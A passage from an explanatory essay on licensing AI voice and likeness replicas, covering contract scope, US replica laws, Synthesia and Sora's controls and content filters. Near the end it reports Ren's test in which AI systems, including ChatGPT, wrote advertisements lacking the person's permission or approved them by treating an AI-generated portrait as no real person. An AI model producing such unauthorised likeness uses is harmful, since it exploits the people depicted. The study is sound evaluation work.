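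But many rules that restrict these deals are meant to protect other people. The 2023 film agreement stops producers from using replicas to fill the background roles they must hire people for. That protects other background actors, much as a minimum wage protects workers from competitors who would accept less.

Limiting what people can agree to can also strengthen their position. If studios could ask for unlimited future rights at the time of hiring, actors who refused would lose parts to actors who agreed, and soon nearly everyone would agree. The agreement doesn't let studios ask, so nobody loses a part by refusing. It does disadvantage the occasional actor who would happily sell unlimited rights at a good price. That seems worth accepting when a job depends on the answer. Such a limit is harder to justify for Ana, who can turn down a company she has never worked for and keep narrating,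 at least while publishers still want to hire human narrators.

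## Which uses the permission covers, and for how long

Suppose Ana can say no without losing other work, and she decides to say yes. She still has to settle the scope of her permission, meaning the uses, places, period and users it covers. A clone can be used to read any text, but her permission can be narrower.

### Two contracts that allowed too much

In October 2024 Adam Coy, an actor and director in New York, sold a company called MCM the use of his face and voice for one year, for $1,000. A few months later his partner's mother found videos in which his replica claimed to come from the future and announced coming disasters, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms*. The videos didn't break the contract, which ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco.

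The South Korean actor Simon Lee found his replica on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes presented as a gynaecologist or surgeon. It recommended lemon balm tea for losing weight and ice baths for acne. Lee said his contract prevented him from getting the videos removed.

The two men had different complaints. Lee expected to appear in advertisements and wouldn't have minded "a nice advertisement", but he had no say over what his replica was used to sell. Coy had thought he would become an animated character. He called watching the videos "surreal", though he also said the deal was decent money for little work.

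Coy's contract permitted everything except three subjects, so it allowed uses that nobody had foreseen. Even a lawyer who spent a week adding to the barred list might not have thought of time travellers. A contract that forbade everything except a few listed uses would have excluded unexpected ones.

Whether Coy morally consented to the prophecies depends on what determines which uses a permission covers. If it is what he had in mind, he didn't consent, because he was picturing a cartoon. If it is what MCM could reasonably take him to mean, the signed contract is strong evidence that he did. But on Dougherty's account of consent, MCM can rely on that contract only if it told Coy what he needed to know. If nobody at MCM told him that the replica would look like him, the contract is weak evidence that he agreed to the videos.

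### Choosing the terms

Narrow terms protect Ana from uses she would hate and leave her free to sell other uses to someone else. Wide terms are worth more to the company, so they should bring her a higher fee, and they save both sides from renegotiating whenever a customer wants a new use. But some limits cost the company almost nothing, and Ana should insist on those first.

The purpose of a use matters most. If Ana permits only audiobooks, she excludes diet-pill advertisements, telephone sales and party political broadcasts without naming them. She might also exclude uses she would have welcomed, such as museum audio guides. To allow for this, the licence can let the company propose new purposes, each of which needs her agreement.

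The channel is where people hear the clone, and it matters because a sentence from a paid audiobook can sound very different as a ten-second clip on TikTok. A company that makes audiobooks loses little by agreeing to stay off social media, except perhaps for short samples that promote the books.

A territorial limit protects Ana less than it appears to, since a file published in one country can reach the others within minutes. Its main value is that she can license the clone only for North America and sell the British rights to another company. Someone with no other buyer gives up little by agreeing to worldwide use.

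Ana can't check what her clone says in Korean, so she wouldn't notice a bad translation or a slur. But the clone could bring her income from books in languages she can't read aloud. She could permit a language on condition that someone fluent in it checks the recording.

A licence has to settle how long customers can make new speech and how long they can keep selling what they have made. A publisher won't want to withdraw an audiobook after twelve months, and a game may stay on sale for a decade, so the permission to sell finished work needs to last a long time. The permission to make new speech can be much shorter. If it lasts a year or two, Ana can see what customers did with the clone before she renews, and ask for more money if it was popular. The lawyer Alyssa Malchiodi told the news agency AFP that "broad, perpetual and irrevocable language" is a major red flag.

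A list of barred subjects works best when added to a list of permitted purposes. A ban on health claims would have stopped the promotions for the tea and the ice baths while still allowing the advertisements Lee was happy to make, which a ban on all advertising would have ruled out. But a ban is useful only if somebody enforces it. The British actor Connor Yeates signed a three-year contract with the avatar company Synthesia for €4,600, and in 2022 he discovered that customers had used his image to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Synthesia says a gap in its enforcement let a few such videos through.

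Approving every script sounds like the safest term, but it takes too much time once many people use a clone. Suppose customers submit 5,000 scripts a month and Ana needs two minutes for each:

5,000 × 2 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

That is a full-time job. Her $1,200 fee comes to $100 a month, so she would earn about 60 cents an hour. Approving whole books would be more realistic, since twenty titles a month at five minutes each would take her an hour and forty minutes.

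A licence can let only one named publisher use the clone, or anyone who pays. Ana can complain to a named publisher, which has a reputation to lose. A company that rents out clones needs many customers to make money, so it can't accept a limit of one publisher, but it can rent only to businesses whose identity it has checked. The licence should also forbid the company to transfer the clone to a new owner without Ana's agreement.

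Training other models requires separate permission. The company may want to use Ana's recordings to improve a general speech model that speaks in other people's voices. This won't harm her reputation, since nobody will hear her. But the model may compete with her for work, and deleting her clone won't remove what the model learned from her recordings. The company should pay her for this use. It should also ask for this permission separately and let her refuse without losing the deal, as HeyGen does in the United States.

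### The suit against Lovo

Coy and Lee had signed contracts that allowed the uses they disliked. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, saying it went beyond what they had agreed to. Lovo is one of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested.

According to Lehrman's account in a 2025 opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, an anonymous user of Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, paid him in May 2020 to record his voice for "research purposes only". The user, whom Lovo's lawyer later identified as a Lovo employee, told him the research would be internal and academic. Sage says she received similar assurances. According to Skadden's summary of the case, *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the actors were told explicitly that Lovo would not use the recordings commercially or broadcast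 them.

The actors allege that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. They also say it promised paying customers full commercial rights over whatever they generated, including audiobooks and advertising, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's digest *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025). Lehrman had asked for a guarantee, but only about the scripts. Anyone in his position today should ask about the voice, because a company can sell a clone without publishing the recording behind it.

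On 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge asks whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling didn't establish what Lovo had done. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that Oetken let the actors pursue their claims for breach of contract and violation of their right of publicity but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. A copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's original recording survived.

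The contract claims survived because there was a written record. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the judge relied on the Fiverr messages and the site's terms of service as support for the claim that Lovo had exceeded what the actors agreed to. Lehrman would have had a much harder time if he had received the same assurances by phone.

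The actors filed a revised complaint three weeks later, and Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the claim about using their recordings to train AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) records that the company filed on 27 May 2026 under Chapter 7, the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company sells what it owns and closes. The judge paused the case the next day, before a hearing planned for 16 June, and it still appears to be on hold.

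Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure presumably excludes anything Lovo might have owed the actors. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* adds that the court lists it as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors should expect little or nothing. Even a strong claim against a small provider may be worth very little, so Ana has good reason to ask for her fee in advance.

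### What US law asks of a licence

Legislators have also tried to stop companies from writing such wide contracts in the first place. California's *Labor Code section 927*, which began as Assembly Bill 2602, makes a clause about a replica unenforceable if three conditions all hold:

1. The clause lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
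3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas. If she relies on a lawyer, she must also have signed or initialled clearly stated terms.

The law covers new performances by a replica from January 2025 onwards, in contracts for personal or professional services. It cancels only the replica clause, not the whole contract.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), the bill's author wanted to stop contracts that granted full use of a performer's voice and likeness forever, and said the bill would require informed consent and proper representation. The statute requires less, because a company can either give Ana a specific description or negotiate with her lawyer, and doesn't have to do both.

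There is a case for the second half of that rule, since a lawyer can tell Ana what a vague clause might allow, and she may decide that a higher fee is worth the risk. But the lawyer can't tell her what the clone will say, so the rule protects her better from a bad bargain than from signing something she doesn't understand.

The first condition may also exclude many people who need the law's protection. If a studio uses a replica in place of three days' acting, the replica clearly does work the actor would otherwise have done. But nobody was going to hire Adam Coy to play a visitor from the future, so a company in MCM's position could argue that its replica replaced no work of his.

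The second condition also has an exception. A clause without a specific description can still be enforceable if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the person recorded. Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* concludes that a clause with a broad description can be enforceable on this basis.

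New York's law, which the State Senate publishes as *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), has almost the same three conditions but is less clearly drafted. Read literally, the part about lawyers applies only when the person had no lawyer and the terms weren't clearly stated, so a company could argue that clear terms with a separate signature are enough even if Ana had no lawyer. A court might reject that reading, since the legislature was evidently trying to do what California did.

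The two states also define a replica differently. In California it must be readily identifiable as the person, while in New York it must be so close that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real thing. Two social media creators had clones that their followers could recognise but also find fault with. Those clones would probably count as replicas in California but might not in New York.

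Tennessee took another approach with its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024 (the ELVIS Act), which added voices, including simulated ones, to an older law on names and likenesses. People can sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing the use is unauthorised, or who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is making unauthorised copies. The Act doesn't specify how detailed an authorisation must be or how long it may last, and Tennessee lets people sign these rights away entirely. It therefore has the weakness that SAG-AFTRA found in other rights of publicity, and would help Ana more against a stranger who cloned her than against a company whose vague clause she had signed.

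The US Senate's proposed *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is stricter. While alive, people could license the right to their own voice and likeness but not give it up. To be valid, a licence would have to be in writing, be signed by the person, and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These requirements would apply even if the person had a lawyer, but not to licences under a union agreement that covers replicas. The earlier draft let a representative sign for a living adult, but the Judiciary Committee's version doesn't. A click might still count as a signature, because federal law has recognised electronic signatures since 2000.

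The bill would limit a licence to ten years, even if its terms set a longer period. A licence for someone under 18 would last at most five years, end on their eighteenth birthday and need a court's approval. These limits would apply mainly to new material. Customers could go on using finished work for decades after the licence expired, if its terms allowed that.

Congress has considered versions of this bill since a discussion draft in 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The latest version passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it on his own, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz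 torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. In early December it had still not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What counts as specific

California, New York and the federal bill all use the phrase "reasonably specific description", but none of them defines it. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American group, offers an interpretation in *CA AB2602 and NY S7676*. Its checklist includes the project's title, the product, the platforms, the length of use, the genres and roughly how much the replica will say, for instance a ten-hour audiobook or twelve lines in a game. The performer should also learn whether the script contains slurs, sex or violence, whether it takes a political or religious side, and whether the replica will speak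 live. She should know which company's software will make the replica and whether her recordings will train other models. Any use outside the description needs new consent.

NAVA is more generous to performers than the statutes are. It says performers are owed a description unless they have both a lawyer and a union contract, whereas in California having one of the two can release the company from that duty. The checklist is also written for casting a particular project. A company that rents out Ana's clone can't name next March's books, but it can describe the kind of book and send her the titles as they come in.

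Several common phrases fail any sensible version of the test. "All media now known or later invented" doesn't describe a use. "To improve our services" could mean fixing a bug or training a new product. "Including but not limited to" turns a careful list into examples. "Research purposes" is more misleading because it sounds narrow, but a software company might count nearly everything it does before a product goes on sale as research.

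A drafter can test a clause by giving it to two people who didn't help write it and asking each separately which of ten proposed uses it covers. If they disagree about four of the ten, the clause isn't specific enough.

This test measures only clarity, though, and a clear clause can still be bad. "Any advertisement for any legal product" would pass easily, and it would let a company use Ana's voice to advertise the diet pill. Coy's list of barred subjects was fairly clear too. The laws push companies to describe the uses they intend, but don't require those uses to be modest.

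### Two versions of Ana's licence

The company's first draft might contain a clause like this:

> The Narrator permits the Company and its customers to use her voice, including synthetic versions of it, for audiobooks and other commercial purposes in any medium, for one year and afterwards as reasonably necessary.

Ana could send back another:

> For twelve months from 1 February 2027, the Company may let publishers whose identity it has checked use a clone of the Narrator's voice to narrate nonfiction audiobooks in English, for sale or library lending in the United States and Canada. The clone may not read advertising, political campaign material, sexual content, or medical or financial advice. Each book needs the Narrator's approval, based on its title and a one-page summary, and if she does not reply within seven days, the book is not approved. The Company may not use her recordings or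 the clone to train any other model, or transfer the clone to anyone else. Finished audiobooks may stay on sale for seven years.

Five requests then arrive.

| Proposed use | First draft | Ana's version |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher wants a gardening book for American shops | Allowed | Allowed if Ana approves the book |
| A supplement company wants a diet-pill video for social media | Allowed, as a commercial purpose | Barred |
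| A publisher wants a guide to herbal remedies, with doses | Allowed | Unclear, because a remedy may be medical advice, but Ana can refuse the book |
| A charity wants to give the gardening book free to blind listeners in Ireland | Unclear, because giving it away may not be commercial | Barred, because Ireland is outside the territory |
| The company wants to train its next speech model on her recordings | Unclear, though the company would say yes | Barred |

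Ana's version gets one of these cases wrong, because it excludes the charity, which she would almost certainly want to help. But she can fix that with a two-line email. If she had signed the first draft, she would need the company's agreement to stop the diet-pill video, and the company would have a paying customer waiting. A permission that is too narrow is therefore much easier to fix than one that is too wide, at least while Ana is alive and can be reached.

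The company can do less with her version, so it may offer her less than $1,200, or decide that approving books one at a time is too much trouble and hire someone else. If it lowers the fee, she could ask for a payment for each book.

The herbal guide shows why a specific clause benefits from an approval step. However carefully Ana defines medical advice, some book will be a borderline case, and she can read a summary of it faster than two lawyers can argue over whether the clause covers it.

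If Ana signed the first draft in California without a lawyer or a union, and a court treated the deal as a contract for services, the result would depend on the use. Her permission for the gardening book would probably be enforceable under the exception, because the book fits both the contract and the kind of reading she recorded. Her permission for the diet-pill video probably wouldn't be, because she recorded audiobook sentences and an advertisement is a different kind of performance. The law wouldn't apply to the training unless the new model produced her voice, because it covers only new performances by a replica.

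Under the current federal bill, the vague description could invalidate the whole licence, and the company might lose the gardening book as well. That gives companies a much stronger reason to write clearly.

If a lawyer had negotiated the first draft and Ana had initialled clearly stated terms, California's law wouldn't apply to any of it. A lawyer who left the vague clause in place there would leave Ana worse off than if she had signed it alone.

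## Stopping other people from misusing a permitted copy

Ana's version of the licence bars diet-pill advertisements, but a customer can still type the script for one. Unless the company's software refuses the text, Ana may first learn of the advertisement from a listener. Some of the people who might misuse her voice won't be customers, so the licence won't bind them.

A permitted copy can go wrong in four ways, which differ in who could prevent them and in whether Ana's consent matters.

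| What happens | Example | Who is best placed to prevent it | Does Ana's consent cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed user breaks the terms | A publisher makes the clone sell diet pills | The provider, which receives the text before anyone hears it | No, because she permitted only audiobooks |
| A licensed user keeps to the terms but offends her | A publisher has the clone read a gardening book that ridicules human narrators | Ana, if the provider lets her approve each book | Yes, at least on the face of it |
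| An outsider copies her voice from published audio | A fraudster copies it from an audiobook and phones her mother | The provider of the outsider's software, if there is one | No, because the outsider never asked her |
| Her recordings or the clone leak | Someone steals the files from the company | The provider, which stores them | No, although she agreed to the storage |

A careless provider could excuse all four by pointing out that Ana agreed to be cloned, but that excuse has some force only when the user kept to the terms. That was the case for Adam Coy, whose contract allowed the videos he disliked, so a better filter for breaches wouldn't have helped him.

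### Synthesia's actors in state propaganda

Synthesia's customers choose an avatar, type a script and get a video of the avatar reading it. Its stock avatars, which any customer can use, include replicas of paid actors. One of those actors, Connor Yeates, found his face used to promote Burkina Faso's ruler. According to AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025), Yeates needed the money and was sleeping on a friend's sofa when the offer came.

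The actor Dan Dewhirst had a similar experience. Synthesia approached him in 2022 and assured actors that nobody would misuse their likenesses, according to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*. His avatar then appeared in propaganda for the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The videos looked like television news and ran on a YouTube channel called House of News, according to UKTN's *UK startup's generative AI tools used for Venezuelan propaganda* (2023). They celebrated a tourism boom, played down the country's poverty and accused Maduro's opponents of wrongdoing. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* quotes Dewhirst as later saying "I may have lost clients".

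Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, told AFP that the enforcement gap the company admitted involved, among other things, "factually accurate but polarizing" content. A filter that looks for false statements will miss a true one about a coup leader's popularity. Yeates objected to the videos because his face was in them, not because they were inaccurate, so a filter that protects actors has to check a script's subject as well as its accuracy.

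Synthesia has since moved in that direction. In October 2024, nineteen months after the news about Venezuela, it announced that only business customers whose identity it had verified could make political videos, and only with custom avatars (Voica, 2024, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*). Staff also review political videos under the company's content rules. Those rules also bar customers from using stock avatars to report current events, and no avatar may deliver divisive propaganda or promise miraculous cures (Diaz-Gomes, *Disagreeable Content*). Customers may not put stock avatars in paid social media advertisements either (Voica, 2025, *Synthesia launches talent experience program*).

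These rules protect the actors by moving the riskier content to custom avatars, which copy particular people for particular customers. Synthesia reasons that the person shown has agreed to represent the customer. That reasoning works well for a politician who makes an avatar of herself, but less well for the safety trainer whose employer ordered hers, because the rules allow the trainer's avatar to express political opinions that a stock avatar can't. If the employer is a verified customer, the trainer's protection depends on what she agreed with the employer.

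Synthesia checks scripts before it generates the video, which is the right time because nobody has seen the result yet, but the software also blocks innocent videos. Voica (2026) says in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* that the company originally made its filters strict on purpose and is now trying to block fewer legitimate videos. Customers whose videos failed the check used to risk losing the whole project, but can now edit it and try again. This is fairer to people who made a mistake, but it also gives dishonest customers more attempts, so a person should review accounts that keep failing.

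Better rules at Synthesia don't protect people who licensed their faces to other companies. An AFP journalist got an avatar on one rival platform to say outrageous things.

### Sora's permission settings

Synthesia decides what customers can do with an actor's replica, whereas OpenAI tried letting the person copied decide. Its Sora app, launched on 30 September 2025, let people put themselves and one another into short AI-generated videos. To appear in them, a person first recorded a short video with sound. The app used this to make a replica, which OpenAI called a cameo and later a character.

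Each person then chose who could use their replica. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings: "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" (people who follow each other) and "Everyone". In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that people could change their minds at any time and see every video containing their replica, including other users' unpublished drafts. They could delete any of those videos. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that the app also notified them when someone used their replica.

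These controls were unusually good for a free app. The person copied agreed separately from signing up, chose who could use the copy and could watch what they made. Under her licence, Ana can't see a customer's drafts. But people on the app could delete a video only after a stranger had made and watched it, and someone popular could have a lot to review. If strangers made 200 ten-second videos of that person a day, watching them all would take more than half an hour.

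The settings also covered only who could use a replica. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reports that people had almost no control over how their replica was used once they gave permission, so a user could make it argue for political views they opposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let everyone use his likeness. PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content on Sora* (2025) describes the resulting videos, including Altman pretending to be a cat.

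On 5 October, five days after the launch, OpenAI let people add written restrictions on how their replicas could be used. A person could tell the app to keep her out of political videos or never to make her say a particular word. According to the announcement, reproduced by Creative Bloq, many users wanted to make their replicas "available to everyone but retain control over how they're used". A licence with a list of barred subjects gives people this kind of control, and it's odd that the app launched without it. OpenAI later added a strict mode, which limited changes to a person's appearance and kept her out of embarrassing scenes made by users she didn't follow.

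### Videos that passed the filter

The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose the setting that let everyone use her replica. A stranger used it to make a video in which she appeared pregnant, and his profile consisted of similar videos of other women, which she recognised as fetish content. Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) describes several other kinds of sexualised video without nudity, made from the likenesses of women who had opted in.

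OpenAI did filter sexual content, with encouraging test results. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety report published at launch, the filters blocked 98.4 percent of unsafe sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and let through 97.6 percent of harmless ones. The test prompts came from people trying to defeat the filters, so these scores are more impressive than the same scores on ordinary requests would be.

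A test like that measures how well the software applies a rule. A video of a fully dressed pregnant woman breaks no rule about nudity, and most videos of pregnant women are innocent. This one was sexual because of why the man made it and what else was on his profile. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, doubts that any classifier could protect people from such uses, because there are so many fetishes.

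That seems right for software that looks at one video at a time. Software that looked at the whole profile might have done better, as Notopoulos did within seconds. The app could also have let her approve videos by strangers before anyone else saw them, although the man who made this one would still have had it.

Filters miss some violations even when the rule is clear. OpenAI's filter for banned political persuasion caught 95.52 percent of violations and allowed 98.67 percent of harmless videos. Suppose the company that clones Ana had an equally accurate filter, and customers submitted 5,000 scripts a month, including 50 political messages that her licence bars.

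50 × 4.48% ≈ 2.2 barred recordings get through each month

4,950 × 1.33% ≈ 66 legitimate scripts fail each month

Ana's cloned voice would therefore be used for campaigning about 27 times a year, and she might not find out. The company's support staff would spend most of their time apologising to people who had done nothing wrong. Limiting the clone to publishers whose identity the company has checked would probably help Ana more than a slightly better filter, because fewer of them would try to misuse it.

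### Watermarks and the end of Sora

Sora put a moving watermark on videos and attached provenance records, which are data in a file about its origin and edits, to help viewers recognize the videos as artificial outside the app. 9to5Mac reported that some users quickly found ways to remove the watermark. Watermarks help when people share a video without thinking, but do little to stop someone who wants to deceive.

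The settings had no effect outside Sora either. Ordinary people have no practical way to find misuse of their likeness across the open web, according to a critique on the website of the Business & Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct. Someone could delete every Sora video of herself and never find a copy posted on another site.

In March 2026 OpenAI began letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users had to attest that everyone shown had agreed, and the app applied stricter limits to these videos than to those with characters. Even so, a woman who had set her replica to "Only me" could appear in a video if another user attested that she had agreed. For these videos, the user's attestation replaced a recording by the person copied, which had been the strongest part of the system.

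OpenAI published those rules on 23 March and announced Sora's closure the next day, so they had little time to have an effect. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, and a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) gave focus and the demand for computing power as reasons. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) set 24 September as the end date for the version that other companies' software could use.

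The controls disappeared when the Sora app closed, less than seven months after its launch. People whose likeness had already spread to other sites could no longer open the app to see who had used their likeness. Anyone who relies on a provider's settings therefore needs to know what happens to those settings if the provider shuts down the service.

### Outsiders and leaks

Outsiders can imitate a person without using a licensed replica. Soon after Sora's launch, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, although OpenAI had said it blocked depictions of public figures who hadn't opted in. After Cranston complained, he, his union, three talent industry organisations and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 20 October about better protection, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Cranston could complain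 to OpenAI, and he had a union and agents to help him. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, objects that this approach leaves people and estates to search the internet for misuse that the company could have prevented.

Ana's licence barely changes this risk, because current systems need only a few seconds of speech to copy a voice and ten years of her audiobooks are already on sale. The risk rises more for someone with few recordings online, such as a nurse who sells her voice to a company that makes meditation apps. Once the app is published, any listener has a clean sample of her voice. The company should tell her this, because she is agreeing to the publication that raises the risk, even though she isn't agreeing to what an outsider does with the sample.

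If the outsider uses a provider's software, the provider could stop most attempts by asking for a spoken statement from the person copied. If he runs an openly available model on his own computer, no provider can do this, and the remaining defences are the law and the sites where he posts the result. US law was patchy when TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reviewed it. The federal Take It Down Act covers intimate images, but protection against other copies depends on where the person copied lives.

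The company that holds the files is responsible for preventing leaks. It can keep the clone on its own servers, so that customers send text and receive audio without getting the model. It can also delete recordings it no longer needs and store passport scans separately from voice files. For Ana, a stolen recording would reveal little that her audiobooks don't. A stolen fine-tuned model could be worse, because it may copy her more closely than an outsider's quick clone, and a thief could use it without a filter or expiry date. Her consent to storage assumed reasonable security, so the company can't cite that consent if it left the files on an open server.

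### Checking permission at the moment of generation

Most services ask about permission when someone makes a replica and then rely on general filters. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking permission again whenever someone uses the replica. The researchers, who work at Sony AI, mainly have musicians in mind, but the design would suit a narrator.

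One AI agent in the system reads the user's request and identifies any specific person or work it mentions. A second looks these up in a consent registry, a database where people record what they allow, and checks the request against their conditions. If the request meets the conditions, the system generates the result and logs it so that the person can be credited and paid. Otherwise, the first agent tells the user what to change. The system refuses requests for anyone who isn't in the registry, because that person hasn't agreed.

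Their example uses the terms on which the musician Grimes lets people use her voice. A user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice. The registry shows that Grimes allows her voice with material the user created, but not with someone else's song, so the system refuses. It would have refused anyway, because the song isn't in the registry. The user could use her voice for a song he wrote himself.

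Ana's licence would work well in such a system because the registry could hold the permitted purpose, the territory, the approved titles and the end date. The diet-pill script would fail because its purpose isn't permitted. A request in the thirteenth month would fail because the licence had ended, without anyone having to remember the date. The charity that wants to give a gardening book to blind listeners in Ireland would be refused because Ireland is outside the territory, but the refusal could include a way to ask Ana.

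But the design relies on users to be honest about what the software can't check. A customer who declares that a recording is for an audiobook can later use it in an advertisement. Hutiri and colleagues also treat material that a user supplies, such as his own photograph or song, as permitted without a check. If he uploads a recording of Ana and calls it his own, the system needs to recognise her voice, and voice matching makes mistakes.

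Hutiri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software can check such conditions, that people will try to trick it, and that several people with rights in the same work may set conflicting conditions. Companies would have to agree on who runs the registry and how it works across countries. Someone without a licence would choose a service that hadn't joined. The proposal therefore best suits licensed users on a provider's own platform, and a provider could build a version for them today without waiting for the rest of the industry.

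A person can review each use when the uses are few and valuable. Under SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Narrativ, a platform for licensing voice replicas to advertisers, a brand has to name its product and send the performer a draft of the audio advertisement. She can accept or decline each one, set her own price above a minimum, and rule out whole categories in advance. This is one of the few safeguards against uses that are permitted but that she would hate. She has time to listen because each request brings a fee, but she wouldn't have time to review 5,000 scripts a month.

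### Whether AI systems respect a licence

Ren (2026) tested whether AI can judge permission, which Hutiri and colleagues did not, in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, published on 29 November. The test used images of Ren's own face in 1,014 runs on five systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi). Each prompt came from the marketing team of an invented company that wanted to use an image as a speaker portrait in a conference programme or in a paid skincare advertisement. The prompt included a written record of what the person shown had allowed.

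In most runs, the prompt also gave a rule that using a real person's likeness requires that person's valid permission for the stated purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In other runs, the prompt gave no rule, and the system had to write a brief for an image generator and a caption for the skincare advertisement.

| What the record showed | Allowed, with the rule | Wrote the material, without the rule |
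|---|---|---|
| Permission for this purpose | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
| No record found | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Permission for the other purpose only | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| No record, but the company claims she agreed verbally | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |
| Refused | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Withdrawn | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |

When the systems had the rule, they approved none of the 540 requests without valid permission, including repeats in Chinese, with a differently worded prompt and with an edited photograph. If all 540 runs had been independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.55 percent, or one in 180. It could be higher than that because the runs weren't independent: Ren ran each combination three times with the same materials. The systems still did very well at reading a clear record.

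Without the rule, the systems carried out 12 of 75 unauthorised requests. ChatGPT carried out nine of these, each time mentioning the problem with the licence and then writing the advertisement anyway. A marketing team could delete the warning and use the advertisement. A provider can easily remedy this by including the rule with every request.

With the rule in place and no licence on file, the systems approved none of 29 requests that came without a provenance record. More worryingly, they approved 5 of 30 when Ren added one, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as owner of the image's copyright. All 13 approvals involved a portrait that ChatGPT's image generator had made from Ren's photograph and that was labelled as AI-generated in its record. Four of the five systems approved at least one of these requests.

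In all 13 cases, the reason given was that an AI-generated image doesn't show a real person, so the rule didn't apply. But the portrait was recognisably Ren, and the licence record in the prompt referred to the person shown in the portrait. In 9 of the cases, the same answer stated that the use was not authorised, so the system had interpreted the licence record correctly but concluded that it didn't need a licence.

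Everything Ana's clone says is AI-generated, so if a customer took a recording of it to another service, a label accurately saying so could make that service's software more willing to reuse her voice. The rule should therefore state that it covers AI-generated copies of identifiable people, and the software should identify whose likeness a file contains before considering how the file was made. An explicit refusal also helped. With the rule in place, the systems blocked all 30 requests where the person was recorded as having said no, even when there was a provenance record.

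Ren's small experiment used one person's face and three images, only one of them AI-generated, so the labelling mistake might be more or less common with other people. The systems read the records as text typed into the prompt, which is easier than finding and verifying a real licence. They made decisions or wrote briefs but didn't generate any video or speech. Ren also has a commercial project on licensed likenesses, and a tool from the maker of Claude entered the prompts. The experiment shows that the mistake happens, but Ren doesn't claim to know how often.

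### Whether agreeing to a copy means accepting its misuse

Suppose Ana has read all the warnings, passed the quiz and signed, and a customer then gets a political message past the filter. The company might say that she knew this could happen.

There is a case for that reply. People often accept risks in return for something they want, as a rugby player accepts that he may break a finger in a fair tackle. If the company told Ana that its filter would miss a few barred scripts and she took the $1,200, then part of the fee was for accepting those misses. If nobody could accept such a risk, a provider would need a perfect filter before it could clone anyone, and Ana couldn't sell a licence she was happy to sell. Some people do accept it. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his likeness on Sora, and strangers made videos of him shoplifting and giving make-up lessons. Scientific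 American reports that Paul threatened on video to sue over them while clumsily putting on make-up, and the next day announced that he was an investor in OpenAI.

The argument against this is that expecting a wrong is different from permitting it. A woman who gives her neighbour a key so that he can water her plants knows he might steal something, but her knowledge doesn't excuse him if he does. Similarly, the rugby player didn't agree to be punched after the whistle, though he has probably seen it happen. On Dougherty's definition, consent releases someone from a duty, and Ana released the customer only from the duty not to make audiobooks with her voice.

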